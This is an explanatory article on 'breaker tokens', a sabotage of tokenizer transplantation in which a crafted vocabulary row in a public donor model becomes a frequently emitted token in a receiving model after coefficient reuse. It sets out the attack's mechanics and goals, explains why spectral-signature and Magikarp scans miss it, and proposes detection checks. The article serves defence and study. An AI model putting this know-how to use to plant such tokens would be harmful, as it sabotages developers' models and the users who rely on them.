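# Detecting and neutralising sabotaged vocabulary tokens in language models

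## How a new token gets its vector when a vocabulary is moved between models

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number. Models from different developers usually have different vocabularies, so combining two of them first requires giving one model vectors for tokens it lacks. Free tools do this in minutes, without any training. In *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) described a way to abuse this step. An attacker adds what they call a breaker token to a public model. The token does not appear in that model's output, but it begins to appear in a second model's output after a developer transfers the vocabulary. Proposed defences range from statistical checks on the new vector to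 retraining it, and what each can achieve depends on how the vector is produced.

### Input rows and output rows

For every token in its vocabulary, a model stores an embedding row, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many models store two rows per token. The input row represents the token when it occurs in the text the model is processing, and the output row is used to score the token as a candidate for the next position. Other models, such as Liquid AI's 8-billion-parameter LFM2-8B-A1B, use a single row for both. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* that setting a row in LFM2-8B-A1B fixes both the token's input representation and its output score.

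The scoring works as follows. When the model has processed the text so far, its last layer yields a vector h, the last hidden state. For each token t the model takes the dot product of h with that token's output row uₜ: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. A standard function, the softmax, then turns all the scores into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(h · uₜ) / Σₛ exp(h · uₛ)

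The sum in the denominator runs over every token s in the vocabulary. A dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a token scores high when its output row is long and points in roughly the same direction as h. Hidden states change with the text but share a common component, so a token with a long output row in the direction of that component will score well whatever the text is about.

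Adding a token changes none of the existing rows. As long as the text does not contain the new token, its only effect is to add one term to the softmax denominator. If that term is tiny, the model behaves as before. If it is large, the new token takes probability from all the others. Once the new token is generated, it becomes part of the text and the model processes it through the token's input row, so a bad token can also disturb what comes after it.

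### Why developers move vocabularies

Developers fix a tokenizer at the start of training, and it suits the languages they had in mind then. Smith and colleagues wanted better coverage of Hindi, Vietnamese and Thai in a model whose tokenizer had mostly served other languages. Their enlarged vocabulary reduces the number of tokens needed to encode the same text by a factor of about 2.4 for Hindi and 4.0 for Thai. A model runs once for every token it generates, so generation speeds up roughly in proportion.

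Other reasons for moving a vocabulary involve two models at once. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts a few tokens and a large model checks them, which is simplest if both use the same token numbering. In knowledge distillation, a small model learns to match a large one's probabilities token by token. Merging, which averages the weights of several models into one, needs corresponding rows of their embedding tables to stand for the same tokens. Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a widely used open-source toolkit for merging, includes a program for this purpose called mergekit-tokensurgeon. Its documentation recommends the program for making draft models and for distillation between models with different tokenizers. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese-language project that used the program to replace the 151,000-token vocabulary of three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with a 49,000-token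 Portuguese one, which removed about 68% of the embedding parameters.

*TokAlign++* (2026) divides a change of vocabulary into two stages: giving the new rows starting values, and then training them. Developers can skip the training if the starting values are good enough. This is called zero-shot transfer. The receiving model already has rows for tokens that both vocabularies share, but not for tokens that only the other model, the donor, has. Developers can't simply copy the donor's rows for these tokens, because the rows may have a different number of entries in each model. Even if the number matches, the 200th entry in one model doesn't correspond to the 200th entry in the other.

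A developer can crudely initialise the new rows with zeros, random numbers, or the average of all existing rows. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) uses the average, on the grounds that random rows risk destabilising later training and zero rows introduce a magnitude bias. A finer method splits the new token into pieces that are in the old vocabulary and averages their rows. According to *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025), earlier comparisons found this competitive with the alternatives. Smith and colleagues also used this method, and right after the swap their model had lost 5.8 points on an aggregate of benchmarks. Training only the new rows on 600 billion tokens of text recovered 4.8 of those points, and recovering the rest took another 400 billion tokens of training on the whole model. Few people who combine public models can train on that scale, which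 is why a method that needs no training is appealing.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit

A tokenizer transplant gives a receiving model new embedding rows for tokens that only the donor has. (Liu and colleagues call the receiving model the base model.) Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, proposed the method that mergekit-tokensurgeon now uses by default. Orthogonal matching pursuit, or OMP, is an older technique from signal processing for describing a vector as a sum of a few others. Here the others are anchor tokens, the tokens that both vocabularies share. For each new token the procedure runs like this:

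1. Take the donor's row for the new token. At the start the whole row counts as the residual, the part that the chosen anchors do not yet account for.
2. Among all anchors, find the one whose donor row has the largest dot product with the residual, ignoring the sign, and add it to the chosen set.
3. Refit the weights of all chosen anchors by least squares, so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to the new token's donor row. Whatever is left over is the new residual.
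4. Go back to step 2 until the set holds k anchors.
5. Look up the same anchors in the receiving model, multiply each of their rows there by the weight found in the donor, and add them up. The result is the new row.

If dⱼ is the donor's row for anchor j and bⱼ is the receiving model's row for it, the first four steps find weights αⱼ such that the donor's row for the new token is approximately Σ αⱼdⱼ. The fifth step, coefficient reuse, sets the new row in the receiving model to Σ αⱼbⱼ. Only the weights are transferred, so the two models can use vectors of different sizes.

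The weights often make sense to a human reader. Goddard and Fernandes Neto break down the Portuguese token "várias" (several) in Qwen 2.5 into eight anchors, with weights running from 0.208 for "varias", 0.161 for "varios" and 0.151 for "diversas" down to −0.077 for "Brief". But the Chinese word for "profit-making" draws on ".Windows" as well as "-profit" and "lucrative", because least squares can use any anchor that reduces the residual, regardless of its meaning.

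If a model has separate input and output rows, a transplant has to supply both. Liu and colleagues use a definition that combines each anchor's two rows into one vector. They scale each row to length one, add the two, and scale the sum to length one again. One set of weights then serves for both the new token's input row and its output row.

To explain why weights used to combine anchor embeddings in one model should work in another, Goddard and Fernandes Neto cite earlier findings that embedding tables from separate training runs look roughly like rotated copies of each other. If a rotation U takes each donor anchor to its counterpart in the receiving model, it also takes any weighted sum of donor anchors to the same weighted sum of receiving anchors, so the new row ends up in the correct position. They acknowledge that they do not prove such a rotation always exists, and rely on their benchmark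 results instead.

### How good the transplanted rows are

The table gives test results for three model pairs. It shows percentage accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The last column shows how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fewer bits are better. OMP uses 64 anchors per token.

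| Donor vocabulary → receiving model | New rows | MMLU | GSM8K | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → Mistral NeMo 12B | none (original model) | 64.5 | 55.9 | 0.53 |
| | OMP | 62.2 | 14.6 | 0.74 |
| | average of all rows | 59.4 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| | zeros | 58.5 | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 → Llama 3 1B | none (original model) | 36.7 | 6.8 | 0.66 |
| | OMP | 36.4 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| | average of all rows | 36.4 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
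| | zeros | 36.4 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| Mistral NeMo → Qwen 2.5 7B | none (original model) | 72.0 | 82.6 | 0.58 |
| | OMP | 70.6 | 78.0 | 0.68 |
| | average of all rows | 68.4 | 79.0 | 0.75 |
| | zeros | 68.7 | 77.8 | 0.77 |

The first pair is the most informative because the two vocabularies share only about 71,000 tokens and the tool had to build well over 50,000 rows. OMP kept most of the exam score there and did clearly better on running text than filling the new rows with zeros or averages. In the second pair, the vocabularies overlap by 86%, nearly all the English tokens are shared, and the exam hardly uses the new rows. Zeros therefore do as well as OMP, as expected, and the result is weak evidence for the method.

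The collapse in mathematics is probably due to differences in how the models split numbers into tokens. Llama 3 groups digits in threes and so has 1,110 number tokens, while Mistral NeMo and Qwen use one token per digit. OMP must therefore build a token such as "123" from anchors that may not be numbers. In the third pair, which served as a check on this explanation, both models split numbers into single digits, and the loss on GSM8K shrank to under five points.

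OMP is also fast. With 32 anchors per token, it took 74 seconds on one H100 graphics processor to compute vectors for the roughly 41,000 new tokens in the second pair. A rival method, ZeTT, first needed 39 hours of training on eight H100s.

Results vary widely between pairs of models. Liu and colleagues ran OMP transplants without sabotage between five small models and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Qwen2-0.5B's perplexity went from 18.02 to 18.04 when it received the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, a close relative. With Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary, Gemma-3-1B's perplexity rose from 29.06 to 35.35, and Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 26.16 to 596.41. Because a transplant can severely degrade a model even without sabotage, a general loss of quality alone gives a developer no reason to suspect tampering.

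### Other methods that reuse weights

Liu and colleagues also studied CLP, WECHSEL and FOCUS, three methods that other researchers devised for moving a model to a new language. Like OMP, all three use the new token's donor row to determine the weights, then build the new row as a weighted sum of the receiving model's anchors. They differ in how they calculate the weights. CLP measures the cosine similarity between the donor row and each anchor, sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. FOCUS gives every anchor a positive weight that grows exponentially with its similarity. WECHSEL learns a linear map from the shared tokens, uses it to carry the donor row into the receiving model's space, and mixes the nearest anchors there. Liu and colleagues locate the weakness in the weighted sum and argue that a better formula for the weights would not remove it.

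The limits on the weights affect what can go wrong. In CLP, FOCUS and WECHSEL, the weights are never negative and sum to one, so the new row is a weighted average of anchors and cannot be longer than the longest anchor. OMP allows negative weights and does not require them to sum to one. Goddard and Fernandes Neto consider this an advantage because OMP can produce vectors that averaging cannot. CLP and FOCUS use only the direction of the donor's row, so a very short donor row yields the same new row as a long one pointing the same way.

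These methods did badly in Goddard and Fernandes Neto's comparison, which left out the further training that the original recipes include. FOCUS lowered Mistral NeMo's MMLU score to 23.0%, about what guessing among four answers would give. With further training on two billion tokens, the Llama 3 1B model's score under FOCUS rose from 27.0% to 34.4%, not far below the untouched model's 36.7%.

### When the same weights give a different vector

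A two-dimensional example with two anchors shows what coefficient reuse can do. The anchors' rows are (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) in the donor, and (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) in the receiving model. All four vectors have length one. The weights are 1 and −1, so the new row is the first anchor's row minus the second's.

| | Donor | Receiving model |
|---|---|---|
| First anchor | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second anchor | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
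| New row, weights 1 and −1 | (0.04, −0.28) | (1.6, −0.8) |
| Length of the new row | 0.28 | 1.79 |

Subtracting one anchor from the other gives a short vector in the donor, where the two point in almost the same direction, but a vector longer than either anchor in the receiving model, where they point apart. For two vectors of length one, the squared length of their difference is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 0.96 in the donor and −0.6 in the receiving model, so the squared lengths are 0.08 and 3.2. The new row is therefore more than six times as long after the transplant, even though the tool made no error and the fit in the donor was perfect.

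To illustrate the effect on generated text, suppose these vectors are output rows, the three tokens are the whole vocabulary, and the last hidden state is (2, −1) in both models. In the donor, the anchors score 2 and 1.64 and the new token scores 0.36, which gives it about a 10% chance of coming next. In the receiving model, the anchors score 2 and −2 and the new token scores 4, which gives it about an 88% chance. The new token's score is always the first anchor's score minus the second's, so it is low in the donor, where the anchors score almost alike in this context, and high in the receiving model, where their scores are far apart.

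A long vector alone does not make a token frequent. With a hidden state of (1, 2), the new token in the receiving model scores 0 and both anchors score 1, so the new token is the least likely of the three. To make a token appear whatever the prompt, an attacker has to aim for a vector direction that scores high with the hidden states of many different texts.

The example also shows the limits of the rotation argument. A rotation preserves every angle and length, so if the receiving model's anchors were an exact rotated copy of the donor's, no choice of weights could give a short vector in one model and a long one in the other. Real tables match only roughly, and an attacker can exploit the mismatch. Even an exact match would not completely rule out an attack, because the two models' hidden states need not be related by the same rotation as their anchors. Liu and colleagues use the term asymmetric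 realizability for the general phenomenon, in which one set of weights produces different results in the two models. They built tokens that exploit it in many pairs of real models.

### What the attacker can and cannot change

The attacker in their scenario can only publish a copy of a public model with one extra entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary and an embedding row for it. If the model has separate input and output tables, the entry has a row in each. He does not change the donor's other weights, and he has no access to the receiving model, the transplant tool or the computer the developer runs it on. Earlier work on sabotaged merging, which Liu and colleagues discuss, assumed that the attacker compromises an entire model before uploading it.

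The weights of both models and the tool's code are public, so the attacker can work out in advance which row the tool will produce in a given receiving model. He also chooses the text that the new token stands for, since that is just an entry in the tokenizer's file. Depending on that text, a token that keeps appearing could make a service useless, put an insult into otherwise normal answers, or leave a hidden mark that lets him recognise the output later.

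The rest depends on the developer, who must pick the altered donor, combine it with a receiving model against which the token works, use a tool that reuses weights, and accept the new rows without examining them. Liu and colleagues note that the default workflow of mergekit-tokensurgeon accepts the rows automatically. Nobody has measured how often all of these conditions are met in practice. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, a web page by Liu, Yu and colleagues about the same work, overstates the case when it says that every merge across model families passes through some version of this step. The ordinary merge command in mergekit has simpler rules for a token that one model lacks, such as borrowing another model's row or averaging the available rows. And a team that extends its own tokenizer, as Smith and colleagues did, builds the new rows from its own model's old ones, without using any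 rows from outside.

In such a transplant, the harmful vector does not exist until the tool computes it. The row that the attacker publishes can be short and harmless in the donor, so anyone who tests the donor will find a model that works.

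## Outlier tests built for other faults: spectral signatures and scans for under-trained tokens

A developer who wants to check a downloaded vocabulary could use tests built for older faults. Spectral signatures find poisoned examples in a training set, and the Magikarp scanner finds vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in a model's training text. Both methods rank vectors and flag the extreme ones, so both seem easy to apply to embedding rows. Liu and colleagues ran part of the Magikarp scanner on breaker tokens. They do not report testing spectral signatures, so the case against using that method here is based on its mathematics and its record elsewhere.

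### How spectral signatures work

An attacker who can add examples to a training set can teach a model a hidden rule, known as a backdoor. He puts a small mark, the trigger, on some examples and gives them all the label he wants. The trained model then behaves normally except on inputs with the trigger. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed a way to find and remove such examples. They worked with CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 training examples for each of ten labels. In one of their attacks, they changed a single pixel to grey in pictures of planes and labelled the pictures as birds.

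The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all examples with one label, and record the vector that a late layer of the network computes for each. This vector is the example's representation, R(x).
3. Compute the average R̄ of these vectors and subtract it from each.
4. Find the direction v along which the centred vectors vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
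6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the suspected number of poisoned ones, and train a new network on the rest.

This worked well on CIFAR-10. In the worst case in the main results, the removal step missed 57 of 250 poisoned images. Removal and retraining still cut the share of test images with the trigger that got the attacker's label from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean images. In most other cases, the step missed fewer than ten poisoned images, and often none.

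Using a late layer matters because the signal was too weak to detect when Tran and colleagues applied the same calculation directly to the pixels. Their explanation is that the network learns to amplify the trigger during training because it is strong evidence for the label. By the last layers, the representations of poisoned images differ as a group from those of clean ones. Even there, vector length alone did not separate the two groups well, because their lengths overlapped substantially.

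### Why one added row is too few

Suppose a share ε of the vectors is poisoned, and their average lies at a distance Δ from the average of the clean ones. Mixing the two groups adds variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ² along the line between their averages. If this is large compared with the natural variance, the direction v turns towards that line and the poisoned vectors get high scores. In the CIFAR-10 data, for example, adding the doctored planes to the birds raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

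Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The smaller the poisoned share, the larger the gap has to be. With 5% poisoned examples, the averages must lie about 11σ apart.

With one sabotaged row in a vocabulary of 151,000, the size of Qwen3's, the share ε is 1/151,000 and the required distance grows to about 950σ. In a model with 1,024 numbers per row, a typical ordinary row lies at most 32σ from the average. The theorem therefore covers a sabotaged row only if it lies about thirty times farther out than a typical row, and such a row could be found simply by measuring lengths.

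The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a test could succeed without meeting it, but the variance formula suggests this is unlikely. A new row at a distance of 32σ adds less than 1% of σ² to the variance along its own direction. The ordinary vocabulary therefore still determines v almost entirely, and the new row's score depends on how far it lies along a direction unrelated to the sabotage.

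Several breaker tokens in one file would be only slightly easier to detect with spectral signatures than a single one. Liu and colleagues used one Gemma-2-2B donor against 13 receiving models, with a different row for each, and note that an attacker could prepare rows for a panel of popular models in advance. Thirteen rows among 151,000 would still need a gap of about 260σ. The rows would also have to be displaced in the same direction, which is far from certain when each targets a different model.

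The procedure is also hard to apply to a zero-shot transplant, because the developer neither starts from training data nor trains a new network. It also removes a fixed share of examples whether or not anyone has poisoned them. This does little harm when it discards a few hundred clean images, but it does real damage when it discards ordinary words from a vocabulary.

Liu and colleagues write that "spectral filters" miss breaker tokens. These filters measure how much of a row lies outside the few directions in which the donor's hidden states vary most, which is a different test from spectral signatures.

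### The record on poisoned data

Even for its intended purpose, the spectral signature test is less dependable than the first results suggested, because it relies on poisoned examples forming a separate group and some attacks don't produce one. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) ran the test on poisoned images whose representations lay close to those of clean ones. They gave the algorithm the poisoned category, which a real defender would not know, and let it flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned. It still flagged no poisoned images for most pairs of categories, and in its best case it found almost half of them.

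Natural variety among clean examples is less of a problem, at least on a small scale. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class of pets, which spread the clean representations more widely, the test still removed all but a handful of the poisoned images. An embedding table is far more varied, with words from many languages alongside punctuation and fragments of code.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, adapted the test to models that predict a function's name from its code. Their triggers were dead code, lines that never change what a program does. Some triggers varied between examples, and a varied trigger can leave traces in several directions. The researchers therefore replaced the single direction v with the top k directions, settling on k = 10, and scored each example by the length of its projection onto all of them.

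The results depended heavily on which vectors they used. With a model that processes code as a plain sequence of tokens, the output of the encoder (the part that condenses the input) let them remove at least 97% of the poisoned examples in 14 of 16 settings, but only 3.9% in one of the other two. With code2seq, which works from a program's syntax tree, they never detected more than 31.9% of the poisoned examples using the encoder's output. Vectors from code2seq's attention mechanism worked much better.

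Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi scored 10,000 programs, 5% of them poisoned, using learned token embeddings, and the scores did not separate the poisoned programs from the clean ones. They were classifying whole programs, so this isn't a direct test of single embedding rows. But it fits with what Tran and colleagues saw in raw pixels, which is that the useful signal arises deeper in a network that has trained on the poisoned examples. A breaker token involves no poisoned training, so there is no reason to expect that signal.

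Removing most of the poisoned examples may not be enough either. In one code2seq experiment, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi removed 96.0% of them, and the backdoor still worked 31.6% of the time after retraining. The training set was so large that the remaining 4% amounted to roughly a thousand examples.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a better configuration would help. The usual one, which later researchers adopted from the 2020 work, uses ten directions and removes 1.5 times the poisoned share. Le and colleagues compared it with 28 configurations on models that write short summaries of code, using three kinds of trigger: a fixed piece of dead code, dead code drawn at random from a grammar, and an adaptive trigger that takes the surrounding code into account. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the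 time. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded after the suspect examples were removed and the model was retrained.

| Trigger | Poisoned share | Usual configuration | Best configuration found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
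| | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

Le and colleagues count the usual configuration as suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, but the attack success rates differ in only five. The sixth is presumably the adaptive trigger at 1%, where both configurations stop the attack and only the quality of the summaries differs. Their average improvement of 41.67 percentage points is calculated over all six.

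No configuration was best everywhere, so a defender who doesn't know the poisoned share will have trouble choosing one. At a poisoned share of 1%, using ten or more directions left an average attack success rate of 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for fewer than ten. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better on average, though the difference was well within the margin of error. There is also no obvious type of example that the test misses. Le and colleagues found that the missed poisoned snippets were longer than the detected ones when the vectors came from the model CodeBERT, but shorter when they came from another model, CodeT5.

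They also found that recall, the share of poisoned examples that a test removes, only weakly predicts whether the attack survives. Across all their experiments, the rank correlation between recall and protection was 0.311, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When 5% or 10% of examples were poisoned, it was close to zero. They recommend a different measure, the share of clean examples among those that remain, which had a correlation of 0.761 with protection. Researchers can use it to compare defences, but a defender in the field can't calculate it, because that requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

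In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model, the attack with a fixed trigger succeeded every time, even though 99.92% of the examples remaining under the improved configuration were clean. The improved configuration halved the success rate for the other two triggers, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. Le and colleagues chose this configuration on the assumption that the defender knew how the attack was set up.

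### How the Magikarp scanner works

The Magikarp scanner, from *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), at least starts from the right object, the embedding table of a finished model. It was built to automatically find glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that the model has hardly learned to use. They arise because developers usually create the tokenizer separately from training the model, and often from different text. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text gets an entry even if it is rare in the model's text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which could induce strange behaviour when it occurred in a prompt.

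The scanner begins with the model's weights. If the model has separate input and output tables, the scanner uses the length of each token's input row. Training on a text changes a token's input row only if the token occurs in the text. Many training recipes also shrink all weights a little at every step, so the row of a token that never occurs tends to become short.

This doesn't work for output rows, because training changes those all the time. Every token's score enters the softmax, so each step lowers the scores of the tokens that were not the right answer. In the simplest form of training, a wrong token s with output row uₛ receives the update

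uₛ ← uₛ − η P(s) h,

where η is the size of the step, and P(s) and h are again the token's probability and the last hidden state. A token that never occurs is never the right answer, so every update pushes its row away from the current hidden state. Hidden states share a common component, and the rows of all unused tokens therefore drift in much the same direction.

For models with a single table, the scanner uses this drift. It averages the rows of some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders the developers reserved. A high cosine similarity to this average suggests that a token had little or no training.

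The weights alone can only identify tokens that may be under-trained. The scanner therefore takes the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious values, about 3,000 in a vocabulary of 151,000, and gives the model prompts that should make it produce each one. If the token's probability stays below 1%, the scanner confirms it as under-trained. Land and Bartolo found such tokens across a range of models.

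The second step confirms that a token is under-trained if the model cannot produce it even when the prompt calls for it. A breaker token has the opposite fault in a receiving model, which produces it unprompted.

### The scanner's rules on breaker tokens

Liu and colleagues, who call Magikarp the standard scanner for *mergekit*, checked breaker tokens for all 20 ordered pairs of five small models. They describe two rules, both based on weights:

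- The low-length rule flags a row whose length is among the lowest 1% in the vocabulary. It flagged the breaker token in 5 of the 20 pairs.
- The similarity rule flags a row that closely resembles the average of known unused tokens. It flagged none.

They say the breaker tokens evaded the scanner's "adversarial-detection criterion", meaning the similarity rule, on all 20 pairs. That name is misleading, because Land and Bartolo designed the scanner to find under-trained tokens, and a token can resemble unused placeholders without anyone having tampered with it. The similarity rule missed all 20 breaker tokens, and the two rules together missed 15.

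The low-length rule flags 1% of a vocabulary by construction, so its hit rate of 25% (five of the 20 pairs) is far above chance, even allowing for the pairs sharing the same five models. A developer can also act on a warning whatever caused it. Liu and colleagues therefore seem too quick to dismiss the five hits as a sign of a short row that has nothing to do with sabotage.

The warning would be hard to use, though, because in a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens the same rule flags about 1,500 rows, and nearly all of them will be harmless. The attacker also decides how long the published row is, so we have no reason to expect the same hit rate against an attacker who knows the rule.

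Liu and colleagues also did not test the full scanner. They report no prompting step, and they kept only the lowest 1% of tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo pass the lowest 2% on for prompting. A few more breaker tokens might have fallen within the lowest 2%. The scan seems to have covered only the donor, since the explanation for the five hits concerns the donor's row.

The prompting step would confirm the breaker token as under-trained if its probability in the donor stayed below 1% even when a prompt called for it. That would be a fair description of the token in the donor, but the scanner would only list it among neglected vocabulary entries, without indicating what happens after a transplant.

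In the receiving model, the prompting test would probably not flag the token. A token that the model produces in answer to unrelated questions should easily exceed 1% when a prompt calls for it. The similarity rule would probably miss it too. The update formula implies that training pushes unused output rows away from the common component of the hidden states, whereas a breaker token's row has to point towards it. The token should therefore rank among those *least* similar to the unused ones.

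This suggests using the same measurement to look for the opposite extreme, new rows that point unusually strongly along the common component of the receiving model's hidden states. Liu and colleagues do not report such a scan. It would have to run after the transplant, on the row the tool computed.

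## Testing the new row in the receiving model

The harmful row exists only after the transplant tool has computed it, so a developer has to look for it in the receiving model. The first defence Liu and colleagues suggest on their web page is to verify new rows at transplant time, but they say they did not fully evaluate any of their suggested defences. An appendix to their paper describes an audit in more detail, but without results. There is still a strong argument for the idea, because a token can appear often only if it scores high in the receiving model, and a developer can measure those scores.

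### From quarantine to admission

The suggestions scattered through the paper add up to a procedure with four steps:

1. Keep the transplanted model out of service until someone has tested its new rows.
2. Examine the new rows as vectors. Compute how high they score in the receiving model, and how well the anchors reproduce them in the donor.
3. Compare the model's behaviour before and after the transplant. Look for a jump in perplexity, worse answers and endless repetition, then for single tokens that have become much more frequent. Also try an almost empty prompt, such as one space, and several sampling temperatures (the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token).
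4. Admit or reject the rows. If the changes are small and spread over many tokens, repeat the transplant with other settings. If one token dominates the answers to unrelated prompts, or the model fails even when it always picks its likeliest token, discard the donor's files. Start again with a trusted donor or another transplant tool.

Liu and colleagues mention the first step in one sentence of their introduction. In their appendix, the developer quarantines files only after a test has raised an alarm. For the second step, they give a theorem about score checks and briefly mention reconstruction checks. To evaluate the attack, they measured benchmark results in receiving models and each breaker token's emission rate, the share of responses in which it appears at least once. These measurements also show what parts of the third step would have found. The advice to try another tool is also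 untested. Liu and colleagues designed separate breaker tokens for OMP, CLP, WECHSEL and FOCUS, but do not report what happens when a token designed for one method passes through another. It is unclear whether Arcee AI has since added any check of new rows to *mergekit*.

Checks before admission have a precedent elsewhere in model merging. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon) proposes two checks for public LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights that fine-tune a model). A developer confirms that the adapter belongs to the right version of the model and that it changes the weights by more than a trivial amount. Adapters that failed such checks inflated the paper's measure of interference by about ten percentage points. Neither check concerns vocabulary rows, but the finding shows that public model hubs contain files that a simple inspection would reject.

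### Why a frequent token must score high

With output row u and last hidden state h, a new token τ has the score h · u, also called its logit. If S(h) is the sum of exp(score) over all other tokens, the new token's probability is

P(τ) = exp(h · u) / (S(h) + exp(h · u)).

Suppose the model writes a response of T tokens by sampling from such probabilities. The expected number of times that τ occurs is the sum of its probabilities over the T positions. The chance that it occurs at least once can't be larger than this expected number, so

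mean probability per position ≥ emission rate / T.

A token that appears in half of all 256-token responses must therefore have a mean probability of at least 0.2%. In a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, the average probability is 0.0007%, so this minimum is nearly 300 times the average. Many services drop the least likely tokens before sampling. If they keep the tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, as Liu and colleagues did, the 0.2% minimum falls by at most a tenth.

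This is the main advantage over tests on the donor's row. Liu and colleagues prove that a test using any single number from that row, such as its length, can fail if the attacker can change the number without changing the row that the tool produces in the receiving model. He can then give the donor's row an ordinary length and keep the attack intact. Such changes don't help him against a test on the resulting row, because that row stays the same. To lower the token's mean probability in the receiving model, he has to make the token rarer.

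However, an attacker does not need the token to have a high probability at each position. If its probability is at least q at every step, its emission rate over T tokens is at least 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ. With q = 1% and T = 256, the rate is at least 92%. A developer who checks only the model's top few choices at each step could miss such a token.

### Ranking new rows by mean probability

A check based on this argument would run as follows:

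1. Run varied text through the receiving model and store the last hidden state at every position.
2. Multiply each hidden state by each new output row to get the scores, and convert them to probabilities with the formula above.
3. Average each new token's probability over all positions, and rank the tokens by the result.

The check doesn't require generating text. Running the model once over a passage gives a hidden state at every position, and the same states can be used to test all the new rows. It helps to calculate S(h) from the old tokens alone, because otherwise a sabotaged token that takes 95% of the probability leaves at most 5% for any other token and could hide a second sabotaged token. This is a realistic case, since Liu and colleagues put five breaker tokens into a single Gemma-2-2B donor.

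Averaging the probabilities works better than averaging the scores. If a token scored extremely high in a few contexts and very low in all others, its mean score would look ordinary, but those few contexts would still raise its mean probability.

The ranking should also account for how common each token is, because a harmless new token for a common word should have a high mean probability. One option is to split the same text with the new tokenizer and count how often each new token occurs. A good language model's mean probability for a token is close to the token's frequency in that text. If a token makes up 0.01% of the text and the model gives it 1% on average, the model overestimates its frequency a hundredfold.

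As a second basis for comparison, a developer could treat a thousand anchor tokens as new, have the tool rebuild their rows from the remaining anchors, and compare the rebuilt rows with the real ones. That would show how far a harmless transplant typically distorts a token's probability. Nobody seems to have published such figures, so the check's rate of false alarms is unknown. In the closest available evidence, Liu and colleagues added tokens with random rows to two model pairs, some of ordinary length and some several times longer. None of these tokens appeared in any response from the receiving model, which suggests that a token rarely becomes frequent by accident. But a real transplant creates tens of thousands of rows, so even a small share of failures would produce many false alarms.

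A full transplant replaces the tokenizer, so the finished model splits text differently and processes parts of it through new input rows. Its hidden states can therefore differ from the original model's. A developer can first screen the new rows with the original model's hidden states, then repeat the check with those of the finished model.

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a related rule, which rejects a row if its probability reaches a limit q* in a share δ or more of the tested contexts. For a token that passes,

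emission rate ≤ 1 − (1 − q*)ᵀ + δT.

The first two terms cover ordinary contexts, and δT covers the rare ones in which the token exceeds the limit. The bound is useful only if the limits are strict. For responses of 256 tokens, setting both q* and δ to 0.01% gives an upper bound of about 5%. If δ is 1%, the last term alone is 2.56, so the bound does not restrict the emission rate.

To show with 95% confidence that the token exceeds the limit in less than 0.01% of contexts, a developer needs about 30,000 independent contexts in which it never does. Neighbouring positions in one passage are not independent, so the real number is higher, but it is still easy to reach by processing existing text. The guarantee holds only if the token exceeds the limit no more often in use than in the test. Liu and colleagues did not test the rule on real models.

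### What prompt tests can rule out

A developer can also generate responses and count how many contain each new token. Unlike the score check, this test also covers the input rows, which can spoil the rest of a response once a new token has appeared in it.

Liu and colleagues generated one response of up to 256 tokens for each of 256 prompts from three sets: general instructions, reading-comprehension questions and school math problems. If none of the n responses to a set contains the token, the upper end of the 95% interval they use is

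1.96² / (n + 1.96²),

which is about 1.5% for n = 256. The table shows what this means for tokens of different frequency, assuming that the responses are independent and that the test prompts resemble those in service.

| True emission rate | Chance that 256 responses include the token | Responses needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 1 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 2,995 |
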